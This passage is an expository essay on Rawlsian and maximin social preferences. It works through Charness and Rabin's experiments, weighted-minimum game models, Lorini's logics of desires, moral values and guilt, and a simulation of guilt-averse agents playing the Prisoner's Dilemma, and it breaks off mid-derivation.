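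Much of the evidence for inequity aversion comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, but they might do so to punish the proposer rather than because they dislike inequality. Charness and Rabin tested this by letting player A first choose between an equal split and leaving the decision to player B. When A had turned down 500 each or 750 each, only 6 of 58 people in B's role chose to leave both players with nothing. Charness and Rabin conceded that the result provides only limited evidence about why people reject offers in the ultimatum game.

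Some people seem to dislike being behind and act on it when doing so costs them nothing. When player B got 400 either way and could give player A either 400 or 750, 31% of 26 people gave A only 400. These choices might also come from a wish to do better than others rather than a dislike of inequality.

### Games between players with Rawlsian preferences

Charness and Rabin's function counts a person's own payoff both separately and in the social part. *When your gain is also my gain* (Mármol Conde, Zapata Reina and colleagues, 2020) removes the separate term. In its model, every player starts with the same list of everyone's utilities, multiplies each utility by a personal weight and judges the outcome by the smallest result.

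With two players, player i puts weight w on their own utility uᵢ and 1 − w on the other's utility uⱼ, and maximises min(w·uᵢ, (1 − w)·uⱼ). Counterintuitively, a larger w makes the player start protecting the other's utility sooner, because the player's own weighted utility rises faster and the other's soon becomes the smaller of the two. At w = 1/2 the player maximises the unweighted minimum. At w = 2/3 the player stops pursuing their own gain once they have half as much as the other.

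Mármol Conde and colleagues classify agents by their attitude to other people's results and link the types to these weights. The same four researchers had earlier studied players who add up weighted utilities instead of taking the minimum. The types in that model include "pro-social" and "pro-self" agents. *Agents with other-regarding preferences in the commons* (Monroy Berjillos, Caraballo and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to shared resources.

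The 2020 model covers games in which each player chooses an amount and earns a return per unit that depends on the total. Such games can represent firms whose output lowers the market price or herders who share a pasture. The main result in *When your gain is also my gain* describes each player's best response in terms of the weights and the best response of an ordinary selfish player. For two players, it yields a complete description of the equilibria for all weights.

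Suppose, for example, that two firms produce m₁ and m₂ units, and each earns 12 − m₁ − m₂ per unit. If firm 1 were selfish, its best response would be to produce (12 − m₂)/2. Since both firms earn the same amount per unit, their profits are proportional to their outputs. As long as m₁ is below (1 − w)/w times m₂, firm 1's own weighted profit is the smaller one, so it tries to raise its own profit, as a selfish firm would. Beyond that point, the rival's weighted profit is smaller, and extra output from firm 1 would reduce it further by lowering the price. Firm 1 therefore produces the smaller of (12 − m₂)/2 and (1 − w)/w times m₂.

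| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Outputs in profitable equilibria | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| w = 1/2 | Selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| w = 1/2 | w = 1/2 | Any equal outputs up to 4 | Up to 18 each |
| w = 2/3 | Selfish | 2.4 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 23.04 |
| w = 2/3 | w = 2/3 | None | None |

Two firms that care about the plain minimum can reach the best joint result, where each produces 3 units and earns 18. But they can also stay at 4 units each or get stuck at much lower outputs, so they face the same problem of expectations as two players in an assurance game. Against a selfish rival, a firm with w = 1/2 gains nothing from these preferences, and a firm with w = 2/3 does worse because of them. If both firms have w = 2/3, each tries to produce half as much as the other, and no profitable equilibrium exists.

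Any w strictly between 0 and 1 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. Defecting against a cooperator leaves the cooperator with 0, so the weighted minimum is 0 however small the other player's weight. The threshold of 1/3 disappears because Row's own payoff no longer counts separately.

Mármol Conde and colleagues think this kind of function suits utilities that cannot compensate for each other. One of their examples is education, where a high level in one part of the population does not make up for a low level in another. Some of their other examples involve little concern for others. A rich district might want to help a poor one nearby because it fears social conflict, and a researcher might help a weaker colleague because their own funding depends on the group's reputation. An agent that maximises the minimum could therefore be acting out of self-interest, and an observer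 could not tell this from its choices alone.

### Experiments with the chooser's own money

In Charness and Rabin's experiments, 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions in 29 games for real money. The simplest were dictator games, in which one person alone decides what everyone gets. Three of these let B give up money to help a worse-off A. If δ = 1, one can calculate how large λ must be for B to choose the generous option.

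| B's selfish option | B's generous option | λ needed | Share who chose the generous option |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets 700, A gets 200 | Both get 600 | 1/5 | 73% of 22 |
| B gets 600, A gets 300 | B gets 500, A gets 700 | 1/3 | 33% of 36 |
| B gets 800, A gets 0 | Both get 400 | 1/2 | 22% of 32 |

The Rawlsian function correctly predicts that generosity falls as the required λ rises. The second game has the same threshold as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only a third of people met it. But the second game is the only one of the three in which the generous option leaves B with less than A, so some people may have refused out of envy.

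Charness and Rabin also estimated a single set of preferences from all 903 choices that B players made in the two-person games, treating departures from it as errors. They found that B players gave a weight of about 0.42 to the other player's payoff when that player had less, and close to zero when that player had more. This is almost exactly the Rawlsian function with λ = 0.42. A player with that λ would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they thought the other player was at least about 79% likely to cooperate. The same λ implies that a typical person would be generous in the second game in the table, but most people were not. Charness and Rabin warned that their estimates depend on which games they chose and do not show how people differ.

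One of those differences concerns the total. B could choose 400 for both players, or 375 for B and 750 for A. The second option lowers the minimum, so no one with δ = 1 would choose it, whatever their λ. About half of the participants chose it, giving up 25 so that A could have 350 more. This choice requires only a small concern for the total, since λ(1 − δ) only has to be at least 1/14.

Two three-person games give rough evidence about δ. In both, player C divided money between A and B without knowing C's own payment, which did not depend on the choice.

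- In the first game, 46% of 24 people chose 400 for both A and B over 750 for one and 375 for the other. If they cared only about A's and B's minimum and total, this implies a δ of at least 0.93.
- In the second game, 82% of 22 people chose 400 for both over 1,200 for one and nothing for the other. This implies a δ of at least 1/2.

On this reading, most people give the minimum more weight than the total, and nearly half give the total very little weight. But in both games the option with the higher minimum was also the equal one, so a person who simply likes equality between others would have made the same choices.

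Charness and Rabin compared how well different theories fit the choices in the two-person dictator games. Preferences that value both players' payoffs, and value the other's more when the other is behind, were consistent with 97% of choices, compared with 75% for inequity aversion and 68% for selfishness. The 97% overstates how well the first theory predicts choices, because the theory often allows either option. In cases where a theory allowed only one option, the first theory was right 54 times out of 62, and inequity aversion 49 times out of 106.

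The function with fixed λ and δ leaves out how people react to being treated badly. In Barcelona, 48% of people gave up 25 so that A would get 750 instead of 400, but only 7% did when A had first turned down 550 for each player. Charness and Rabin called this "concern withdrawal" and extended their model so that players give less weight to anyone who shows too little concern for others. If Column defects, a Row player who withdraws concern will defect because they think Column no longer deserves help, while one who cares about the minimum payoff will defect to avoid being left with 0.

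### Choosing for other people

It is hard to separate people's idea of fairness from their self-interest when their own money is at stake. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel avoided this problem in 2004. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) reports that their participants divided money between others while their own payoff stayed fixed. Charness and Rabin cite a 2001 paper by Engelmann and Strobel as further evidence against the idea that people lower others' payoffs to reduce inequality.

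Gates and colleagues wanted to know what an assistive robot should do when it serves several people who want different things. They asked participants to act as a manager who chooses one drink for two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would like each of four drinks and repeatedly made such choices. In one example, the drinks have the following utilities:

| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Difference |
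|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 |

Maximin selects the second drink, and maximising total utility selects the third. Minimising inequality selects the first, even though both guests would be happier with the second. The fourth drink gives one guest the highest utility available.

In most of the problems, one drink was best by several of these standards at once, so a single choice revealed little. Gates and colleagues therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the goals that best explain many choices. Maximin explained the choices best. Maximising the total also fitted them, and minimising inequality fitted them less well.

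Participants moved towards maximising the total when Gates and colleagues told them they were themselves players in the task. In later experiments with several steps, participants applied maximin to the task as a whole instead of to each step.

Gates and colleagues asked participants what the manager should do rather than what would be fair, which makes the results more useful to robot designers. But the task was unusually favourable to a simple rule. Participants saw exact utilities for both guests on a common scale, while a real robot would have to estimate these. Neither guest was needier than the other or had done anything to deserve a better drink. All utilities were positive, so the worst-off guest never suffered, and people might be more or less willing to sacrifice total utility if a guest did suffer.

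### A comparison of 476 utility functions

Most experiments compare only a few utility functions. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 476 to find the one that people use when they predict how others will divide payoffs. These included functions based on the minimum, which they call Rawlsian or Leontief forms.

In the main experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 73 students played in groups of four to eight. In each round, a chooser picked one of two allocations and another player predicted the choice. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, which allowed 625 combinations. In a separate experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four computer-controlled players with fixed preferences, such as selfish or utilitarian ones. The researchers ranked the utility functions by statistical criteria that reward good fit and penalise extra parameters.

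None of the Rawlsian forms won. The best function has seven parameters and combines self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt with an exponent that makes large payoffs and large gaps count for more than their size. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other's, one function of this kind is:

U = S·x^γ + A·y^γ − E·max(y − x, 0)^γ − G·max(x − y, 0)^γ

Here S, A, E and G are the weights on self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and γ is the exponent. On average, participants gave their own payoffs about three times as much weight as the other person's. About 27% had a negative weight on altruism, meaning they preferred the other person to get less.

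The winning function has no minimum term, but this is only weak evidence that people do not care about the worst-off, because in a two-person game the function can represent that concern without one. When γ is 1, setting S to 1, A and E to 0 and G to λ gives exactly Charness and Rabin's function with δ = 1. Stanley and colleagues estimated a γ above 1, so the match is only approximate.

The exponent γ also affects how reliable the separate estimates of altruism, envy and guilt are. When γ is 1, a person with slightly more altruism and less self-interest makes the same choices as one with slightly less envy and more guilt. The data can distinguish them only when γ differs from 1. About 16% of participants had a negative weight on their own payoff, which seems unlikely to reflect what they wanted. The participants were unpaid students with eight seconds for each response, so some of these unusual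 preferences may be noise.

A better test of the Rawlsian forms would need games with at least three people. For example, a player with 10 units could choose between giving one unit to a player with 8 and giving it to a player with 1. Either gift reduces the total gap between the giver and the other two players by the same amount, but only the gift to the player with 1 raises the minimum.

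## A logic of agents with desires and moral values

Charness and Rabin's function adds a term for self-interest to a term for concern for others, but it doesn't explain why a person has either. Emiliano Lorini, a logician at the French research organisation CNRS in Toulouse, has developed logics that derive an agent's preferences from its desires and moral values.

### Self-regarding and other-regarding agents

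Lorini first worked with a simpler contrast in *From self-regarding to other-regarding agents in strategic games* (2011). The paper proposes a modal logic of joint action, belief, individual payoff and group payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a joint action is a strategy profile, such as "Row cooperates and Column defects". Each outcome has a payoff for Row, one for Column and one for the group. If Column cooperates in every outcome that Row considers possible, then Row believes that Column will cooperate.

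A self-regarding agent performs an action only if it believes the action maximises its own payoff, so a self-regarding Row never cooperates. Other-regarding agents also consider what the group gets, for example out of fairness or reciprocity, and their decisions can depend on whether they think others are willing to act for the group.

"Group payoff" could mean the sum of the players' payoffs or the lowest one. If Row cares only about the sum, it cooperates even when Column defects, so its beliefs about Column affect its choice only if the modeller adds a reciprocity condition, such as Row caring about the group only when Column does too. If Row cares only about the lowest payoff, its beliefs matter without such a condition, because its best choice already depends on what Column will do.

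If Column were poor, had refused to cooperate in the past, and now needed help, a reciprocating Row could refuse to help, but a Row who maximises the minimum would help for as long as Column was worst off.

### Desires and moral values

Lorini separated desires from moral values in *On the Logical Foundations of Moral Agency* (2012) and *A Logic for Reasoning about Moral Agents* (2016). The 2012 paper extends STIT logic, whose central operator means that an agent "sees to it that" something is true. Lorini's survey *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions* (2017) covers the psychology behind the distinction.

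According to the survey, someone who desires a thing takes pleasure in imagining it, which motivates them to get it. A person who desires sushi enjoys the thought of eating it and so goes to the restaurant. Someone who holds a moral value thinks that a state of affairs ought to come about because it is good in itself. They need not find it pleasant to live up to the value or unpleasant to violate it.

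Desires and values also have different origins. Bodily needs such as thirst activate many desires. Some moral values, perhaps including fairness, may be innate products of evolution, while people acquire others by adopting the norms of a group they identify with. A citizen who has adopted her country's norm of paying taxes pays partly because she thinks she should, so she would have a reason to pay even if nobody could punish her.

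A machine's designer has to supply both its desires and its moral values. Lorini imagines a robot that looks after an old person and whose "desire" to give them their medicine becomes active every day at 4 pm. Words like "desire" and "pleasure" are only labels here. The formal model uses numbers to rank outcomes and works the same way if the robot feels nothing.

A modeller who separates desires from values can represent two kinds of moral dilemma. In the first, a desire conflicts with a value, as when Adam and Eve want to eat the forbidden fruit but are obliged not to. In the second, two values conflict, as when a Catholic soldier feels obliged both to kill the enemy in defence of his country and to respect human life.

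### Moral sensitivity

In the slides *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (2017), Lorini traces his approach to a 1982 essay by Harsanyi. Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences, which guide most of their behaviour, from the ethical preferences they would have if they judged everyone's interests impartially. Lorini's distinction between desires and moral values matches this only loosely, since Harsanyi's personal preferences can include concern for family and friends. Lorini's logic can also represent moral standards other than Harsanyi's average utility.

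In the logic, each outcome has a desirability and an ideality for each agent. Desirability says how well the outcome satisfies the agent's desires, and ideality says how well it meets the agent's moral values. Suppose both are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum, max. The agent also has a moral sensitivity m on the same scale. Lorini's propositions about preferences fit this formula:

utility = (max − m) × desirability + m × ideality

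An agent with moral sensitivity m = 0 prefers whichever outcome is more desirable, regardless of how ideal it is. Lorini calls such an agent purely hedonistic. A purely moral agent, with m = max, considers only ideality and prefers the more ideal outcome. Most people are somewhere in between. Lorini thinks that culture or genes fix a person's moral sensitivity, while a designer sets it for an artificial agent.

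Two further propositions in Lorini's slides state when desires or values alone settle a preference. Suppose one outcome has ideality k and another has a lower ideality g. The agent prefers the first, however desirable the second is, if

m × k > m × g + (max − m) × h for every h on the scale.

Here h is the desirability of the second outcome, and the condition assumes that the first has zero desirability. The condition is hardest to meet when h = max, so it amounts to m(k − g) > (max − m) × max. The proposition about desires is symmetric. If k and g are desirabilities, the agent prefers the first outcome regardless of the idealities when (max − m)(k − g) > m × max.

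Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, eating the fruit has a desirability of 9 and an ideality of 0 for Eve, while obeying has a desirability of 2 and an ideality of 8.

| Eve's moral sensitivity | What she does | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Eats | Her desires alone |
| 5 | Obeys | Both together |
| 6 to 10 | Obeys | Her values alone |

At m = 5, eating is worth 5 × 9 = 45 and obeying is worth 5 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 50, so Eve obeys. But if eating had a desirability of 10 and obeying had none, the figures would be 50 and 40, and Eve would eat. At m = 6, she would obey however desirable the fruit was. An observer has to know an agent's desires as well as its values to predict its behavior near the middle of the scale, which is a drawback if a designer wants to guarantee how a machine will behave.

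### The worst-off payoff as ideality

Lorini's logic does not require a Rawlsian standard, but his game-theoretic model of guilt uses one by defining ideality as the lowest payoff. In that model, an agent's utility also depends on what it could have done instead. One can calculate the effect of using the same standard in the formula above.

Let desirability be the agent's own payoff πᵢ and ideality the lowest payoff of any player. Dividing the utility by max, which leaves every preference unchanged, gives:

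(1 − m/max) × πᵢ + (m/max) × min(π₁, …, πₙ)

This is Charness and Rabin's function with δ = 1, and m/max plays the part of λ. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma already run from 0 to 3, so they can serve as the scale. Row's utilities before dividing by 3 are:

| Row | Column | Desirability | Ideality | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
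| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row defects at m = 0, is indifferent at m = 1 and cooperates at m = 2 or 3. The indifference at m = 1 matches the earlier threshold of λ = 1/3. At m = 2, Row's values alone are enough for it to cooperate, since 2 × 2 is greater than 1 × 3, so Row would still cooperate if mutual cooperation had no desirability.

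The threshold of 1/3 depends on measuring desirability and ideality in the same units. A designer might reasonably give the most ideal outcome the top score of 3, which means multiplying every minimum by 1.5. Row would then cooperate with a cooperator once m/max reaches 1/4 instead of 1/3. The value of m is therefore a poor measure of how moral an agent is until the designer explains how the two scales relate.

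### Goals and caution

The survey also explains how preferences lead to goals. An agent has a goal if it considers the goal possible and prefers achieving it to not achieving it, all else being equal. In Lorini's example, Mary wants a Nikon camera and wants to spend no more than 300 euros, but every Nikon in the shop costs more. She buys nothing, because she prefers any situation in which she stays within her budget to any in which she exceeds it. Lorini therefore calls staying within her budget a motivating goal. Getting the camera is also a goal, but not a motivating one, since she would rather keep to her budget without a camera than exceed it to get one.

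The same test can show how far Row cares about the worst-off. Suppose the goal is that nobody ends up with nothing. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection achieve it. For the goal to be motivating, Row must prefer mutual defection, worth 1, to exploiting a cooperator, worth 3(1 − m/max), so m/max must be above 2/3. With m/max between 1/3 and 2/3, Row cooperates with a cooperator but would rather exploit Column than have both defect. Cooperation in this game is therefore a fairly weak test of concern for the worst-off.

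When Row is unsure about Column, Row's preferences alone do not determine what it does. In Lorini's account, a decision also needs a criterion of rationality, such as maximising expected utility or following the maximin rule. "Maximin" can therefore refer either to one of the agent's moral values, concern for the lowest payoff, or to a cautious way of making decisions.

Combining them has the awkward result that becoming more moral never gives a maximin agent a reason to cooperate. At m = 2, a Row who maximises expected utility cooperates if Column is more than 50% likely to cooperate. A Row who follows the maximin rule defects, because cooperating could give a utility of 0, while defecting gives at least 3. Even at m = 3, this Row is only indifferent, since either choice could give 0.

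*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) also treats moral standards and attitudes to risk separately. A ranked set of values determines how ideal a plan is, and the agent can evaluate its own part of the plan optimistically, pessimistically or by the responsibility it expects to bear.

### What one weighted scale leaves out

The Catholic soldier's dilemma is hard to represent with a single ideality. If killing fully satisfies one value and violates the other, and refusing does the reverse, then giving both values equal weight gives both options the same ideality. Someone choosing between two brands of soap could have the same pair of numbers, so the formula does not distinguish the soldier's terrible choice from a shopper's indifference.

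The scale also handles strict priority poorly. Suppose a designer wants a robot to follow its moral values first and use its desires only to break ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, m = 9 is too low, because a one-point advantage in ideality adds 9 to an outcome's utility and a ten-point advantage in desirability adds 10. At m = 10, desires no longer count and cannot break ties. Allowing m = 9.5 would solve this case, but each further level of priority would need more extreme weights, as with numerical approximations of leximin, and Rawls' own order of priority has three levels.

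*Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, by Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, avoids such weights by using lexicographic preferences, in which a less important standard counts only when options tie on the more important ones. It applies these preferences to an agent's values and desires, and expresses both in linear temporal logic, which can state conditions on a whole course of events, such as "the robot never blocks the fire exit". Lexicographic preferences seem better suited than weights to rules that a machine must not trade away.

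Lorini contrasts Harsanyi's view of morality with one the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1977. For Sen, a moral view can rank whole preference orderings, which philosophers call a meta-ranking. For example, a smoker who prefers to smoke can also think it would be better to prefer not smoking. Weighing the desire to smoke against the value of health yields a single preference, for or against smoking, and leaves out the smoker's opinion of that preference.

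The Prisoner's Dilemma has several orderings that a meta-ranking could compare. As m/max rises, Row's preferences go through three strict orderings:

| m/max | Row's outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Exploiting Column, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, being exploited |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Mutual cooperation, exploiting Column, mutual defection, being exploited |
| Above 2/3 but below 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting Column, being exploited |

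If m = 0, Row has the first ordering and will defect. Row might still think that the third ordering is morally best and the first is worst, and might try to become a different sort of person. The formula can describe Row before and after such a change, but it doesn't represent why Row would want to change. *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini 2021) models one way preferences change, in which an agent adds a new value to those it already has. This model explains what follows from acquiring a value, whereas Sen's idea concerns whether the agent approves of the resulting preferences.

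A meta-ranking can also include orderings that none of these weights produce. Some people think wronging someone is worse than being wronged, so they would rank being exploited by Column above exploiting Column. The lowest payoff is 0 in both cases, so a Rawlsian ideality cannot support this preference, though a different measure of ideality could.

For an agent designer, the main weakness of Sen's approach is that a meta-ranking does not determine what the agent does. The Row who admires the third ordering may keep acting on the first. The designer would also need a rule for when the agent should switch orderings, whereas a value of m, together with the two scales, already fixes the agent's preferences.

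## Guilt as a loss to the worst-off

In Lorini's logic of desires and moral values, the utility of an outcome for an agent doesn't depend on what else the agent could have done, but guilt does. For example, someone who leaves a friend with nothing usually feels worse if they could easily have helped. Lorini built a game-theoretic model with Benoit Gaudou and Eunate Mayor, and later with Roland Mühlenbernd, in which an agent feels guilt when it could have made the worst-off player better off.

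### The guilt formula

*Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) assigns an ideality to every strategy profile of an ordinary game, as in Lorini's logic. In the Rawlsian version, the ideality I(s) of a profile s is the lowest payoff any player gets from it.

An agent's guilt compares this number with the highest ideality it could have reached by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In the notation of Lorini's 2017 slides, where s₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies:

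Guiltᵢ(s) = κᵢ × [max I(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − I(s)], with the maximum taken over i's own strategies s′ᵢ

U\*ᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s) − Guiltᵢ(s)

Here Uᵢ is the agent's own payoff and U\*ᵢ is its guilt-dependent utility. The agent's norm sensitivity κ is zero or more, and an agent with κ = 0 is selfish. Gaudou and colleagues call κ the degree of guilt aversion and add guilt to the payoff as a negative number, which is equivalent.

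Suppose Ann can divide some money between herself and Ben as (7, 0), (5, 1) or (2, 2), with her share first. The best ideality she can reach is 2. If she takes everything, her guilt is 2κ and her utility is 7 − 2κ. The split (5, 1) gives her 5 − κ, and the equal split gives her 2 with no guilt. She therefore keeps everything if κ is below 2, gives Ben 1 if κ is between 2 and 3, and divides equally if κ is above 3.

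Gaudou and colleagues call this emotion moral guilt because it comes from breaking one's own standards, whereas other economic models make guilt depend on what others expect. In *Aversion to norm-breaking*, López-Pérez (2008) had already linked guilt and shame to breaking an internalised fairness norm. He wanted to explain why people in experiments cooperate against their material interest, and why they do so mostly with others who cooperate.

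The formula is modelled on regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In their theory, someone who bets on a losing horse compares the result with what another bet would have paid in the same race, and the difference changes how they value the result. Gaudou and colleagues keep this comparison but apply it to ideality instead of the person's own winnings, with the other players' choices taking the place of the race. Loomes and Sugden thought, on empirical grounds, that the function relating regret to utility should be convex, but Gaudou and colleagues made it linear for simplicity.

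### The transformed Prisoner's Dilemma

When Column cooperates, the lowest payoff is 2 if Row cooperates and 0 if Row defects, so the best ideality Row can reach is 2. Cooperating causes no guilt and leaves Row with a utility of 2. Defecting causes guilt of 2κ, which reduces Row's payoff of 3 to a utility of 3 − 2κ.

If Column defects, the lowest payoff is 0 if Row cooperates and 1 if Row defects, so the best ideality Row can achieve is 1. Defecting causes no guilt and leaves Row with 1. Cooperating causes guilt of κ, so Row ends up with −κ.

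| Row | Column | Row's payoff | Ideality | Best ideality Row could reach | Row's guilt | Row's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 1 | κ | −κ |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2κ | 3 − 2κ |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row of the table, Row feels guilty about being exploited, which makes it doubtful that the formula measures responsibility.

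Cooperating with a cooperator is a best response when 2 ≥ 3 − 2κ, which means κ ≥ 1/2. Against a defector, defecting is always better, since 1 is greater than −κ. Two players with κ above 1/2 are therefore in an assurance game.

If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

2p − κ(1 − p) ≥ (3 − 2κ)p + (1 − p)

This simplifies to 3κp ≥ 1 + κ, or p ≥ (1 + κ)/(3κ).

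| Norm sensitivity κ | Lowest p at which Row cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 11/30, or about 0.37 |

An agent with κ = 0.5 needs to be certain that Column will cooperate, and even then it is indifferent. The required probability stays above 1/3 however large κ becomes.

### Ideality as the sum of payoffs

Gaudou and colleagues also tried a utilitarian ideality from Harsanyi. If ideality is the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating always raises it by 1, so defecting always causes guilt of κ. Against a cooperator, Row gets a utility of 2 from cooperating and 3 − κ from defecting. Against a defector, Row gets 0 from cooperating and 1 − κ from defecting.

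Cooperation strictly dominates when κ is above 1, and defection dominates when it is below 1. At exactly 1, Row is indifferent. Unlike the choices of many Rawlsian agents, Row's choice doesn't depend on what it expects Column to do.

The general definition in the 2013 paper lets an agent give each person's payoff a weight between 0 and 1, called the agent's degree of empathy. If Row gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and Column's a weight of k, defecting lowers ideality by 2k − 1 whether Column cooperates or defects, and Row cooperates if κ(2k − 1) is greater than 1. κ therefore has to be above 1 when k = 1, but above 2 when k = 0.75. With k below 1/2, Row would feel guilty about cooperating. A utilitarian agent in this model can therefore fail to cooperate because it feels too little guilt or because its moral standard gives other people too little weight.

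The content of the norm also matters in other models. *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) adds norms of compassion, universalizability, reciprocity and equity to players' preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this model, the reciprocity and equity norms produced no cooperation.

### Guilt and maximin preferences

The threshold κ ≥ 1/2 describes the same behaviour as the threshold λ ≥ 1/3 for Charness and Rabin's Rawlsian function. The following derivation comes from the definitions and does not appear in Gaudou and colleagues' paper.

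1. Written out in full, guilt-dependent utility is Uᵢ(s) + κ·I(s) − κ·max I(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
2. The last term depends only on what the others do. Once their actions are fixed, it is the same for all of agent i's strategies, so it cannot affect which one is best. If agent i is unsure what the others will do, the expected value of the term is still the same for all of its strategies.
3. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximising Uᵢ + κ·I. Dividing by 1 + κ changes no choice and gives (1 − λ)·Uᵢ + λ·I, with λ = κ/(1 + κ).

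When the ideality is the lowest payoff, this is Charness and Rabin's function with δ = 1. The earlier condition p ≥ 1/(3λ) becomes p ≥ (1 + κ)/(3κ), and κ = 1/2 gives λ = 1/3. When the ideality is the sum, κ = 1 gives λ = 1/2, which was the threshold for δ = 0. So if guilt is linear and the person maximises expected utility, an experimenter who observes only choices cannot tell whether the person feels guilty or simply cares about the worst-off.

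If guilt is not linear, adding an option that a person rejects can change which of the other options they choose. Suppose Ann's guilt is κ times the square of the shortfall in ideality, with κ = 1. If she can choose only between (7, 0) and (5, 1), the shortfall from choosing (7, 0) is 1, so (7, 0) is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to her and (5, 1) is worth 5. If (2, 2) is also available, the shortfall rises to 2 for (7, 0) and 1 for (5, 1). Then (7, 0) is worth 7 − 4 = 3, (5, 1) is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and (2, 2) is worth 2, so Ann switches to (5, 1). With linear guilt and κ = 1, she chooses (7, 0) in both cases, and so does anyone with the matching maximin preferences.

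The equivalence also fails if Row follows the maximin rule for uncertainty. Suppose κ = 4. At worst, cooperating leaves Row with −4 and defecting leaves it with 3 − 8 = −5, so a cautious Row cooperates to avoid the worst guilt. This happens whenever κ is above 3. With the matching maximin preferences, a cautious Row never has a reason to cooperate.

The two functions can rank outcomes differently even when they lead to the same choices. With κ = 1, exploiting a cooperator and mutual defection both have a guilt-dependent utility of 1. The matching maximin preferences, with λ = 1/2, assign 1.5 to exploitation and 1 to mutual defection. So asking people how they feel about outcomes could reveal a difference that their moves in the game do not.

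### Fictitious play

The transformed game has two equilibria when both players have a κ above 1/2, so a model also needs a rule for how the players form expectations. Gaudou and colleagues use fictitious play, a learning rule that G. W. Brown introduced in 1951 to calculate the value of zero-sum games. Each player assumes the other's next move will be a random draw from the other's past moves, and chooses a best response.

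If Column has cooperated in 6 of 10 rounds, for example, Row sets p at 0.6. Row then defects if κ = 1, because cooperating requires p to be at least 2/3, but cooperates if κ = 2, which lowers the threshold to 1/2. In both cases, Row ignores how its move might influence Column's later moves.

The main alternative Gaudou and colleagues discuss is replicator dynamics, an evolutionary model in which nobody learns. They prefer a learning rule partly because of a 1998 study by Cheung and Friedman, which tested both approaches against experimental data. Learning fitted the data slightly better when all the participants belonged to one population and much better when there were two populations.

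### The 2013 simulation

Gaudou and colleagues created 101 agents, one for each value of κ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and the program paired them at random at every step. Each agent kept a separate record of every partner and could not see the others' κ. The first time two agents met, they chose "blindly". After that they followed fictitious play, and chose at random if both moves had the same expected utility. Gaudou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times for each version of ideality. Each run had 5,000 steps, so any two agents met about 50 times per run.

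With the sum as ideality, agents with κ above 1 always cooperated and those with κ below 1 always defected. The less guilt-averse agents earned more because they got 3 from every cooperator, who got 0. The rules imply that a defector in this population averages about 2.81 per round and a cooperator about 1.79.

When ideality was defined as the lowest payoff, agents who felt more guilt had higher average payoffs than those who felt none. Payoffs stopped rising above a certain κ. Gaudou and colleagues measured the game's payoffs before subtracting guilt, so the advantage does not come from feeling less guilt.

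The difference between the two results is consistent with the transformed games. A Rawlsian agent stops cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, whereas a utilitarian agent with κ above 1 never stops. The Rawlsian agent always needs p to be above 1/3 to cooperate, so a selfish partner can exploit it at most twice before its record of that partner makes it stop.

Gaudou and colleagues concluded that Rawlsian moral values emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". The simulation does not support this, because each agent's κ was fixed and no agent died, reproduced or imitated another. It shows that guilt was advantageous in one population, where about 94% of the agents had a κ above 1/2.

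### How a pair begins

The paper reports that the 20 runs showed no variation, "despite the randomness of the first move". The equations predict this for utilitarian agents but not for Rawlsian agents, because utilitarian agents' choices do not depend on expectations, except when κ = 1.

Suppose two agents with κ above 1/2 meet for the first time and each chooses at random.

- **Both cooperate (probability 1/4).** Each now expects cooperation with p = 1, so both cooperate in every later round.
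- **Both defect (probability 1/4).** Each now expects defection with certainty, so both defect in every later round.
- **One cooperates and the other defects (probability 1/2).** In the next round they swap roles, which leaves both with p = 1/2. What happens after that depends on κ.

A simple condition settles the last case. As long as exactly one of the two cooperates in each round, their rates of cooperation add up to 1. Sooner or later they make the same choice, which then becomes permanent, because it moves both players' expectations in the direction of that choice. That choice can be cooperation only if the probabilities the two agents require add up to no more than 1. Leaving ties aside, the pair therefore ends up cooperating exactly when

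1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ < 1

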